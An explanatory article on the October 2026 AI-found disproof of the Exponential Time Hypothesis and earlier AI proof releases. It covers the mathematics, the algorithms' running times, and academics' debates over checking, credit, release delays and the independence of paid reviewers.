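# Human expertise and the division of work between AI companies and academics after the October 2026 disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

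## What did OpenAI and Anthropic disprove in October 2026?

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a conjecture in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what can be computed and what resources that takes. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, proposed it in 1999. They conjectured that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a puzzle about true and false statements, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Most researchers believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers took it as a premise. On 26 October 2026 two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published a proof, found by AI models, that it is false.

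The person who finds a proof normally also checks it, explains it to colleagues and gets the credit, but no person found this one. Computer scientists and mathematicians have since argued about who should do the checking and explaining, and what human expertise is worth once a model can make the discovery.

### 3-SAT and the cost of trying everything

Take three variables, a, b and c, each of which is either true or false, and four conditions on them:

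- a is true, or b is true, or c is true
- a is false, or b is true
- b is false, or c is false
- a is false, or b is false, or c is true

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Setting all three variables to true breaks the third condition. Setting only b or only c to true works, but the other six settings fail. The 3 is the largest number of variables that one condition, called a clause, may involve. k-SAT is the same problem with a limit of k.

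Brute force means trying every setting. Three variables have 2^3 = 8 settings, which a person can check on paper. Thirty have about a billion, and 300 have about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In general, n variables have 2^n settings, so each added variable doubles the work.

Methods faster than brute force existed long before October. The best earlier randomised algorithm takes about 1.307^n steps, or roughly 2^(0.386n). For 300 variables, that is about 10^35 steps instead of 10^90. But the number of steps still grows by a fixed factor with each added variable, and since 2005 researchers had improved that factor only in the fourth decimal place or beyond.

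ETH was the claim that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow states it precisely as the claim that there is some constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT requires time 2^(cn). Because c could be tiny, an algorithm that lowered the best known constant from 0.386 to 0.001 would have been a major breakthrough but would not have disproved ETH.

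Refuting the hypothesis required getting below every such constant, and a subexponential algorithm does this. Its running time is 2 to the power of a quantity that grows more slowly than n, written 2^o(n). For example, if the running time is 2^√n, the exponent is 100 at 10,000 variables, or 1% of n, and 1,000 at a million variables, or 0.1% of n. Whatever the constant c, the exponent eventually drops below cn, so one subexponential algorithm is enough, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains.

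The disproof does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly find the answer to every problem whose answers it can quickly check. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, such as n^2 or n^10 steps. If P ≠ NP, then 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. ETH was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP because it also ruled out running times between polynomial and exponential, such as 2^√n. The new algorithms fall in that range, and their running times still grow far faster than any polynomial.

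They also do little for other hard problems. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that they bring nothing new for Subset Sum (deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total) or the Travelling Salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities). Translating either problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears.

### From 16 to 26 October

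OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both found an algorithm on 16 October. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its model did so "with 14M output tokens and no human input". A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, so 14 million tokens are very roughly ten million words of working. OpenAI had a computer-checked version of its proof on 17 October, dated its manuscript 25 October and published on 26 October. Anthropic published a few hours later, according to Сизов's *ШІ лабораторії Frontier стверджують, що їхні моделі спростували гіпотезу експоненціального часу* (2026).

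Each company published a paper together with a proof in Lean, a language and program for formalizing proofs. Formalizing a proof means converting its reasoning into a form that computers can check automatically (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). Lean can check every step of the proof, but people still have to compare the theorem in the Lean file with the theorem in the paper.

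OpenAI released its disproof alongside two other results, one in harmonic analysis and one in quantum field theory. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described all three manuscripts as "raw research data". OpenAI asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT to organise the study of the ETH result, and their open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, invited colleagues to take part.

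OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but that time is still subexponential, so the Lean proof also refutes ETH. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon University and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that was simpler but gave a slower running time. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler refutation.

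### How fast the new algorithms are

The two papers arrive at the same running time for 3-SAT:

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Fortnow takes this bound from OpenAI's paper, which includes an extra factor that is polynomial in the size of the formula and hardly matters. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, gives the same expression for Anthropic's algorithm. The O stands for an unspecified constant multiplier. Both algorithms count the settings that meet all the conditions. ETH concerns only whether such a setting exists, which follows from the count.

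Majdoddin's description of Anthropic's algorithm shows where the square root comes from. The algorithm turns the counting problem into one large sum, defined on a set of nodes with a line between every two of them and a string of bits on every line. Each node has a table that lists a number for every combination of strings on its lines. Each way of filling in all the strings adds one term to the sum, which is the product of the matching numbers from all the nodes' tables. Computing the sum directly takes 2^S steps, where S is the total number of bits.

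The algorithm rewrites the sum as a combination of other sums, some added and some subtracted, each of which is quick to compute in the right order. It then merges nodes into groups and does the same with the groups. Each further level of recursion squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent per bit by a constant, which is √2 for the best pieces in Anthropic's paper. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so the exponent shrinks by a factor of √2 each time the logarithm doubles, which amounts to dividing it by √log n. The log log n on top comes from a preliminary step that breaks formulas with very many clauses into sparser ones.

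A logarithm grows slowly, and its square root grows even more slowly. Ignoring log log n, halving the exponent as a fraction of n requires log n to quadruple, which means raising the number of variables to the fourth power. If logarithms are base 2 and the missing constant is 1, then at a million variables log n is about 19.9, its square root is about 4.46, and log log n is about 4.32. The exponent is then 4.32/4.46 times n, or about 0.97n, compared with n for brute force.

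| Variables (n) | log n | Exponent, as a share of n |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 = 65,536 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0.97 |
| 2^64, about 10^19 | 64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256, about 10^77 | 256 | 0.50 |
| 2^1,024, about 10^308 | 1,024 | 0.31 |
| 2^4,096, about 10^1,233 | 4,096 | 0.19 |
| 2^20,000, about 10^6,021 | 20,000 | 0.10 |

The last column goes to zero, which is enough to disprove the hypothesis. But it falls so slowly that even in this generous version, the new method would not become faster than the old 2^(0.386n) algorithm until n reached about 2^560.

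The true constant is also well above 1. A constant of 10 would cancel the tenfold saving in the last row, so the method would only break even with brute force at around 2^20,000 variables. A constant slightly above 12 would move the break-even point to 10^10,000 variables. Anthropic's own figure is of this size. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that the company's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables.

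The detailed calculations use a companion bound in Anthropic's paper that depends on the number of clauses m and has no log log term. Its exponent is C times m/√log m, where C is a constant. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the bound falls below brute force when √log m exceeds C. Majdoddin puts this threshold at 2^33,858 clauses, or about 10^10,192, which would make C about 184. Tulsyan reached the same number in a separate note. The threshold is sensitive to bookkeeping, though. A remark in Anthropic's paper puts it at a log m of 8,000, and Tulsyan got it down to 2^7,163 clauses by choosing the free parameters better.

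The numbers are far worse for 3-SAT in general, with no limit on the number of clauses. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's method as published beats the best older algorithms only above 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. The algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper is the same as exhaustive search below about 2^(10^10) variables.

The October results did not make any practical computation faster. Nobody can write down a formula with 10^10,000 variables, let alone solve one, and both papers state that their algorithms are not meant to be run. Better engineering will not change this much, and a usable speed-up would need a new idea. Majdoddin proves, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm built on the same grid pattern as Anthropic's gains anything for general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, however good its constants. Voss points out that the result does not threaten encryption,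 which rests on other problems or on much stronger assumptions.

### The theorems that rested on ETH

The damage is to theory. Computer scientists can rarely prove outright that a problem is hard, so they prove instead that if ETH holds, no algorithm solves it faster than some limit. Such a result is a conditional lower bound. Novaknown reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis.

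A typical case is the search for a clique, a group of k people in a network of n who all know one another. The obvious method is to try every group of k, which takes about n^k steps. Under ETH this was close to the best possible, so researchers who knew that could stop looking for a better method. The proof of that limit assumed ETH, so it no longer applies. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), under which the best running time for k-SAT gets arbitrarily close to 2^n as k grows, is also false, because the new algorithms are subexponential for every fixed k.

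Fortnow points out that theorems that assumed ETH or SETH may still have true conclusions. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* gives the example of a network whose members are arranged in k rows of k, where the task is to find a clique with one member from each row. Trying all k^k choices takes time 2^O(k log k), and ETH implied that no algorithm could be substantially faster. The new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to break this limit, because the direct translations into SAT need either ever longer clauses or too many variables. The problem still looks as hard as it did in September, but ETH can no longer be used to show that it must be.

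Much of what was lost with ETH may be recoverable under a weaker assumption. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990, nine years before ETH. They prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε above zero. To disprove this, an algorithm would have to divide the exponent by a fixed power of n, and the October algorithms fall far short of that. At 2^20,000 variables, with their constant set to 1, they divide the exponent by ten, while a counterexample would have to divide it by 2^200 even with ε at 0.01.

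Brunner and colleagues also show that researchers can still derive lower bounds under the older hypothesis in the usual way, by translating 3-SAT into the problem at hand, but the resulting bounds are somewhat weaker. The details of each translation determine which of the 800 papers can be repaired this way and how much weaker their bounds become.

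## How had AI proofs been released before, and what did mathematicians object to?

Before the ETH disproof, OpenAI had published its models' proofs in two very different ways. In May 2026 it released a single proof along with a paper by nine mathematicians who had checked and reworked it. On 6 October, twenty days before the ETH result, it put 722 papers online at once. The May release drew mostly praise, while the October release also drew anger, much of it about the work that OpenAI had left to others.

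### The unit distance proof in May

The May result answers Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a plain square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid gives more, but its count still grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that, as n grows, no arrangements could keep giving at least n^(1+δ) pairs for any fixed δ above zero. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had found arrangements that do so for some δ.

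The grid works because each point (a, b) stands for the complex number a + bi, and a circle of the right radius passes through many such numbers. The model kept the region fixed and used an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems, whereas a natural way to improve on Erdős is to pick one richer number system and take more and more points from it. As the systems grow, the number of points and the number of unit distances per point both grow exponentially, so the distances per point grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of points.

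The proof lists OpenAI as its only author. According to Computational Complexity, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the argument. Sellke and Sawhney also asked outsiders to check it, including Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory involved and soon convinced himself that the proof was correct.

Litt and eight others then wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI released with the proof. The paper simplified the argument considerably. The model had used many prime numbers at once, so it had to balance the number of primes against the complexity of the number systems. Will Sawin noticed that one prime is enough. The new version takes a few pages, and a reader needs only a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory to follow it.

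The model's paper gave no value for δ. The companion paper's proof yields about 6 × 10^-38, and Sawin soon raised this to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Ignoring constant factors, the number of unit distances per point doubles each time the number of points grows by a factor of about 2^71 with Sawin's exponent, or about 2^(1.6 × 10^37) with the companion paper's.

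The nine also explained why people had missed the construction. Sawin showed that in any one fixed number system, the method gives exactly the bound Erdős already had, so someone who tried a few systems would see no sign that trying more could help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample of this kind and given up. He had thought of using larger and larger systems, but they are hard to reason about and often lead nowhere. Sawin also worked out why the method faces serious obstacles in two related problems, one about unit distances in three dimensions and one about how few different distances n points can have.

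Melanie Matchett Wood thought the same experts could have found a counterexample themselves in a similar amount of time. But before the model's proof, nobody had a reason to bring them together to look for one.

Wood and Victor Wang raised objections that came up again in October. The model's paper does not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature, and Wood wanted mathematicians to agree on rules for such cases. She also pointed out that a published success does not show how often models have wrongly claimed a proof. Wang asked whether researchers who post their papers freely want AI companies to build headline results on them.

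The May release led to more human work on the problem. Senger (2026) released an unfinished attempt, mostly from 2015 to 2021, in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* because so many people had become interested in the problem again. Others translated the proof into Lean. The version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) is 14,831 lines long and assumes two older theorems without proving them.

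But this way of publishing used nine specialists for one short proof. Wang said that checking had gone smoothly because the argument was only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

### From one proof to 722 papers

In August OpenAI released ten results together. The company says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs, and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. This time the complaints were about publicity. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio objects in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the press release did not mention two recent human papers on one of the problems, although OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit them in the manuscript.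 OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

The mass release followed on 6 October, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result had already started a dispute over credit. The manuscripts came from an unreleased model. Reports of the release's size seem to conflict because some count manuscripts and others count groups of manuscripts, each on one problem or a few related ones. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives both counts, 722 preprints on 372 problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results closest to computer science, lists 73 papers in 40 groups in theoretical computer science. Some reports give 377 results, close to the 372 groups that OpenAI published. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, which left 719.

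Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems, about 234, as fully solved, and had solved special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced something publishable on roughly one in eleven.

The best-known result was a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how far the number of primes below x can stray from its predicted value. The model proved that the error is at most roughly x^(7/8), where the full hypothesis gives roughly x^(1/2). "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). Roman Sauer, whose reaction appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found that the solutions of two unrelated problems used one of his favourite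 techniques and two papers that use it. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative.

### Objections to how OpenAI released the proofs

The most common complaint was about volume. Ryan Williams, one of the three academics who now organise the study of the ETH disproof, compared the mass release to a denial-of-service attack on mathematicians, in which someone sends a server so many requests that it can no longer answer its ordinary users. The comparison fits because the papers were cheap to produce but take experts a lot of work to check. OpenAI said that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. Assigning nine specialists to each of the 372 problems, as was done in May, would mean filling 3,348 places.

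Mathematicians can ignore a paper, while a server can't ignore the requests in a denial-of-service attack. But someone working on one of the 372 problems can't really ignore the papers, because they need to know whether their problem is still open. Many of the papers also contain results that mathematicians had wanted for decades, whereas an attacker's requests are worthless.

The papers also depend on one another, which makes them harder to share out. The 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other new papers from the release. One error can also affect several papers. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew and a construction on which the other two relied. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech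 and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Lean does part of the checking. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. The other 419 had no computer-checked proof, and OpenAI warned in its notes that some of the unformalized results "could have issues". The company could have waited until more Lean proofs were ready, or published the finished ones first.

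Releasing one problem a day would have spread the 372 problems over just over a year and let each field prepare for its own results, but the amount of checking would have stayed the same. Any company with a model this productive will sooner or later have more proofs than specialists can read. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Terence Tao warns that mathematicians may go from a shortage of proofs to an overload, and expects that they will have to decide which results matter and how to present them.

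OpenAI accepted some of the criticism of the papers' quality. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with the papers, it promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. It had consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and it set up a procedure for revising and citing the papers. It also said it would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes to help people understand major AI results, though funding can't quickly produce more specialists in a narrow field.

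TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that researchers also objected to the model itself being closed. OpenAI supplied prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October results. This makes it harder to learn how the model found its ideas, though it doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid. In May, by contrast, Arul Shankar could see from the model's reasoning that it had spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although nearly everyone in the field expected none to exist, and that it had become methodical once it found the crucial idea.

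OpenAI could fix this without withholding any theorems, by publishing more of the reasoning or by releasing the model, which it said it was working to do. It was already more open than in May in that it stated how many problems the model had attempted, which partly answered Wood's complaint that the public sees only successes.

### Objections that would apply to any release

Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal for his work on the mathematics of phase transitions, made the harshest charge. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reports his view that the papers had "annihilated" his field, and his warning that the technology could discourage young scholars. Better citations or a slower schedule would not address his objection, because if a model has solved the problems a field was organised around, they are solved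 however the company publishes the proofs.

Interest in unit distances rose after the May release, and people found plenty left to do. This gives some reason to doubt that solving a problem leaves researchers with nothing to do. But that was one problem, and a wide gap remained between the best known constructions and the best upper bound. Researchers are in a worse position if a model solves many of their problems at once and can also attempt the follow-up questions, and the May release provides little evidence about how they would fare.

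Experts quoted in The Straits Times expect the upheaval to affect graduate students most. An established professor whose problem is solved has other problems to work on and usually a permanent job. A doctoral student may have spent three years on one question, and can find out overnight that a file on a website answers it. Part of the shock came from how the results were released, since OpenAI could have told the affected fields in advance which problems it was about to publish on. Supervisors would then have had some time to find their students new topics, though the students would still have lost their original problems.

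Holding the proofs back would not have helped these students either. They would have lost more months working on questions that a company had already answered in private. This is probably the best argument for publishing at once, and it applies most strongly to the students, whom the release hurt most.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, defends the value of the papers on other grounds in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them, some of practical value. Nobody outside OpenAI can start that work while the proofs are secret. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues could already cite a follow-up to the Riemann result.

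A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release altogether, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson answers by imagining the English mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian who sent him pages of startling formulas. Taken literally, the objection would rule out most unexpected discoveries, by people as well as machines. It is stronger as a complaint about labour, because people who did not ask for the papers now have to check them. Aaronson stresses that the association does not speak for mathematicians as a whole, but he still wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

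Publishing early and preparing carefully also conflict less than the two releases suggest. OpenAI could have shown the most important October papers to a few specialists first, as it did in May, and published the rest with a clear warning. A few outside readers might have caught the sign error. This would have delayed some results by days or weeks, which matters little for problems that had been open for decades but would have mattered to a student still working on one of them.

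## How did the October release divide the work between company and academics?

After the complaints about its 722 papers, OpenAI announced the ETH disproof along with a new way of publishing AI proofs. It had three results to release on 26 October and had already asked outside experts, whom it called shepherds, to organise groups to study them. It described the arrangement as an experiment and said its release process was still changing in response to feedback from academics.

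According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement, the shepherds' job is to understand and verify the proofs, write explanations that people can follow, check which earlier work the proofs draw on, and decide how to make the material public. This is nearly all the work normally needed to turn a newly found proof into a theorem that a field can use.

OpenAI justified this split by calling the manuscripts raw research data, which people still have to turn into scientific understanding. The comparison is only partly right, because a proof, unlike a telescope reading, is an argument, and a reader who follows every step knows that the theorem is true. But a correct proof can still be very hard to learn from, and in that sense the manuscripts did need more work. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) describes the company handing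 the work to the shepherds "for completion".

The phrase also lowers readers' expectations of the company. OpenAI had taken responsibility for the correctness of its August papers, and on 6 October it had promised better citations and exposition. Readers don't expect raw data to come with a good introduction or a full account of earlier work, so a company that publishes "data" can leave both to others.

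### Three results and three release plans

OpenAI says the shepherds advised a different release plan for each result. If so, academics had a say in how the work was released, which they did not have on 6 October.

The mathematical result proves the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture says, roughly, that a wave can be sharply concentrated at one moment but has to be smoother on average over a stretch of time. DoNews reports that the proof also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. The mathematicians put the work on the file-sharing site GitHub, according to Сизов, who retells an interview that Ryan Williams gave to TechCrunch. Anyone who wanted to explain it could start at once.

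The computer scientists also wanted the disproof of ETH published immediately, but they set up a working group to organise its study and asked OpenAI to pay for a conference.

The physicists chose to hold their result back. It concerns Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills published in 1954 and that physicists now use to describe the forces inside the atom. The equations work well, but nobody had proved mathematically that a quantum theory obeying them exists. OpenAI's model proved this for pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains the forces but no matter. It then proved the same for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, and for a larger theory that contains the Standard Model of particle physics. OpenAI announced the results on 26 October but gave the proofs only to a group of physicists, who would decide when to publish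 them.

| Result | Who organises the explaining | When the proof became public |
|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing and Kakeya | Anyone who wants to | 26 October |
| ETH | Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, with volunteers | 26 October |
| Yang–Mills and related theories | A committee of five physicists | The last of the material on 25 November |

The plans differ on whether everyone can read the proof and whether anyone is responsible for explaining it. Only the ETH plan gave everyone access and made a group responsible for the explanation from the first day.

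### What the three examiners took on

Impagliazzo and Paturi were examining the refutation of their own conjecture. Williams, who works on the same questions, publicly criticised the 6 October release and three weeks later was organising his field's response to the next release.

The three lent their names cautiously. Their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* begins by saying that OpenAI has informed them of "a claimed refutation" and that their names may appear in connection with its release. It then explains their perspective and invites colleagues to take part. This falls well short of a referee's recommendation to publish. The three signed no non-disclosure agreement and take no payment.

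In his Computational Complexity post two days after the release, Lance Fortnow described their task as verifying and studying the proof. Williams put more emphasis on the work after verification. He told TechCrunch that some parts of the proof are arguably routine, but that two or three looked alien to him and convinced him that the whole community should work on the proof together. The open letter also calls for a discussion of norms for AI contributions to the field.

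The conference was Williams's idea more than OpenAI's. He says he asked for it, or insisted on it, because the disproof affects the work of so many researchers. They have to understand the algorithms, decide what should replace ETH as a foundation, and revisit the papers that relied on it. OpenAI created this work but could say little about how to do it, and three people could not do it alone. It makes sense to ask the company to contribute to the cost.

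### Who explained the proof first

O'Donnell and Kintali wrote the first good explanations without being asked by OpenAI. By 28 October, Fortnow had advised readers who wanted to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's paper, although O'Donnell had neither found the proof nor been appointed to study it.

Others began to find consequences just as quickly. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the new algorithm also says something about computers that can guess. Imagine a machine that solves a problem in T steps if it always guesses correctly. An ordinary machine can imitate it by trying every sequence of guesses, which takes time exponential in T. Subercaseaux observed that for a standard type of machine, the exponent can be made smaller than T by a factor that grows with T:

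2^O(T (log log T)^3 / √log T)

As with 3-SAT, the saving grows too slowly to be useful in practice. But the result extends a fact about one puzzle to a general model of computation. He posted it on social media within two days of the release.

All this activity confused at least one reader. In an anonymous comment under Fortnow's post, they wrote that they were very confused about the size of the improvement because they remembered seeing three different powers of the logarithm, and wondered whether there were "just a lot of simpler versions around". There were indeed simpler versions, with different bounds. A group that kept track of what each version proves would have helped this reader, and doing this is probably a better use of the examiners' time than writing another exposition. The need has grown since then, as Cook was describing yet another simpler refutation on 28 November.

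It is hard to say how much the examiners contributed to this burst of work. O'Donnell and Kintali needed the proof, but they could have read it without an open letter. In the first few days, publishing the proof immediately probably mattered more than appointing examiners. The examiners' part of the job is to bring people together and agree on what to do about the foundations. That takes months, so a count of follow-up papers in the first week would miss it.

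Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers for its release, and Novaknown reported that copies of the same model had checked the work. The release might have served as a comparison if both companies hadn't proved the same theorem on the same day. As a result, most follow-up work is about both proofs, and nobody can tell what would have happened to Anthropic's if it had come out alone.

Anthropic's approach is simpler and has some advantages. Academics don't have to lend their names to a company's announcement, and no small group sees the proof before everyone else. It is also cheaper for Anthropic, which benefits from the examiners' work without having asked for it. A conference on what to do without ETH will help researchers understand Anthropic's algorithm as much as OpenAI's.

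### The physicists' month of delay

The physics result shows what can happen when shepherds also control access. David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, chairs the group, according to the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, published by the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara. The other members are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Their expertise is hard to fault. Jaffe, for example, co-wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills problem, which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving.

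Objections came within a day. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted a statement from agmai.org that called for immediate release. Its writers had great respect for the scientists OpenAI had chosen, but insisted that "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access". They added that OpenAI had attributed an earlier delay to the unfinished Lean proof. OpenAI now said the proof was finished, so they saw no scientific reason to wait.

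The committee did see a Lean proof. On 3 November, in its second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), it said it was checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The committee hoped to release the Lean proof of pure Yang–Mills theory the following week, promised a full day's notice of any release, and attached its written rules and procedures.

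Douglas and colleagues did find problems in their check. They reported in their fourth statement, on 25 November, that the theorem OpenAI had offered in Lean was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. They concluded that a group in their position should hold such material for a short, fixed period, so that it can be published with an account of what it establishes. They point out that the preprint server arXiv already holds papers for a few days while moderators look at them, and that their own questions are harder than the moderators'.

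This answers the claim that a finished Lean proof leaves no scientific reason to wait. But it is a weaker argument for secrecy than it seems, because outsiders with the files could have found the same gap, perhaps sooner, given how fast computer scientists reworked the ETH proof. The delay's real benefit is that people see the proof and its known problems at the same time. That would protect readers from an overstated claim if the claim were also held back, but OpenAI had announced the result on 26 October. For weeks, the public could read the claim but not all of the evidence, which only the committee and OpenAI could see.

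The comparison with arXiv has a similar weakness. A physicist whose paper is waiting for a moderator can still email it to colleagues or put it on a personal website. Douglas and colleagues say that other researchers who have sent them work on Yang–Mills theory can also publish it whenever they like. The committee wanted a policy it could apply to anyone, but a hold is only effective when the author has left the decision to publish to someone else, as OpenAI did.

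Yang–Mills theory is a good example of the value of publishing early. DoNews describes a 2019 conversation in which Yang, then 96, explained that he had hesitated in 1954 because the theory seemed to require a particle with charge but no mass, and no such particle exists. He and Mills published anyway, partly because the theory was so beautiful. Wolfgang Pauli had reached similar results earlier but did not publish because he could not resolve the same difficulty. Later physicists found ways around it, and DoNews counts four Nobel Prizes that depend on the theory.

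The committee eventually conceded the principle, though it still thinks a check before release is valuable. Douglas and colleagues wrote that a group that applies a delay policy should not also set it, and that physicists should decide on one in an open discussion, ideally run by a professional society. Until then, the committee will not delay anything. On 25 November it released all the remaining material as received, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems it already knew about. It will keep publishing assessments and plans to recruit more experts and hold meetings.

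The computer scientists had done something close to this from the start. The physicists adopted the approach thirty days after OpenAI's announcement, after learning that they could warn readers about a proof without withholding it.

### How independent are the shepherds?

OpenAI chose which academics to approach. In ordinary peer review, a journal editor picks the referees because authors would be tempted to pick friendly ones. The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI did not do this for ETH. Two of the three academics had their own conjecture refuted, and the third had publicly attacked the company's previous release. Giving a critic a role could still soften the criticism, and Williams did tell TechCrunch that he is optimistic about AI in science, despite serious worries. But he also used his role to press OpenAI for something the field needed.

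On 15 October, eleven days before the ETH release, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the effort's three backers are OpenAI, Anthropic and the foundation, that OpenAI pledged $5 million, and that the effort will fund mathematicians who evaluate research produced by AI. Euronews' headline, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026), presents the pledge as a response to the anger over the 722 papers.

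The companies whose proofs need checking help to pay the people who check them. Companies also pay their own auditors, and drug makers fund trials of their own drugs. Experience suggests that this causes trouble unless someone else controls the money. Here a foundation with its own funds at stake stands between the companies and the checkers, and the two companies are rivals, so it is harder for either to buy a favourable verdict. A conference that OpenAI paid for directly would have less protection. Its value as an independent event would depend on whether the examiners, rather than the company, chose the speakers and the programme.

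The sums are also small for the work involved. If the whole $15 million went to the 372 problems in the 6 October release, each problem would get about $40,000. Nine specialists, the number who reworked the unit distance proof in May, would get about $4,500 each. That is still far more than the $100 to $1,000 that Leech and colleagues estimate the model's thinking cost for a typical result. If releases of this size continue, the $15 million will provide even less per problem.

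OpenAI's offers of free access reach many more people. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, published in July, announced free use of the company's models for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 over the summer. The offer is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the number to as many as 200,000. The next round has 50,000 first-come, first-served grants, each covering the recipient and up to two collaborators, so it could reach 150,000 people. They get ChatGPT Plus, and by default OpenAI does not train its models on data shared through the programme.

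Not everyone with a free subscription is compromised. OpenAI says that about 1.3 million people a week were already using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics in July, and many of them presumably pay. But free subscriptions make it difficult to find a group of leading theorists with no ties to an AI company. A researcher who relies on a company's model every day may be slower to criticise the company, even if nobody asks for a favour.

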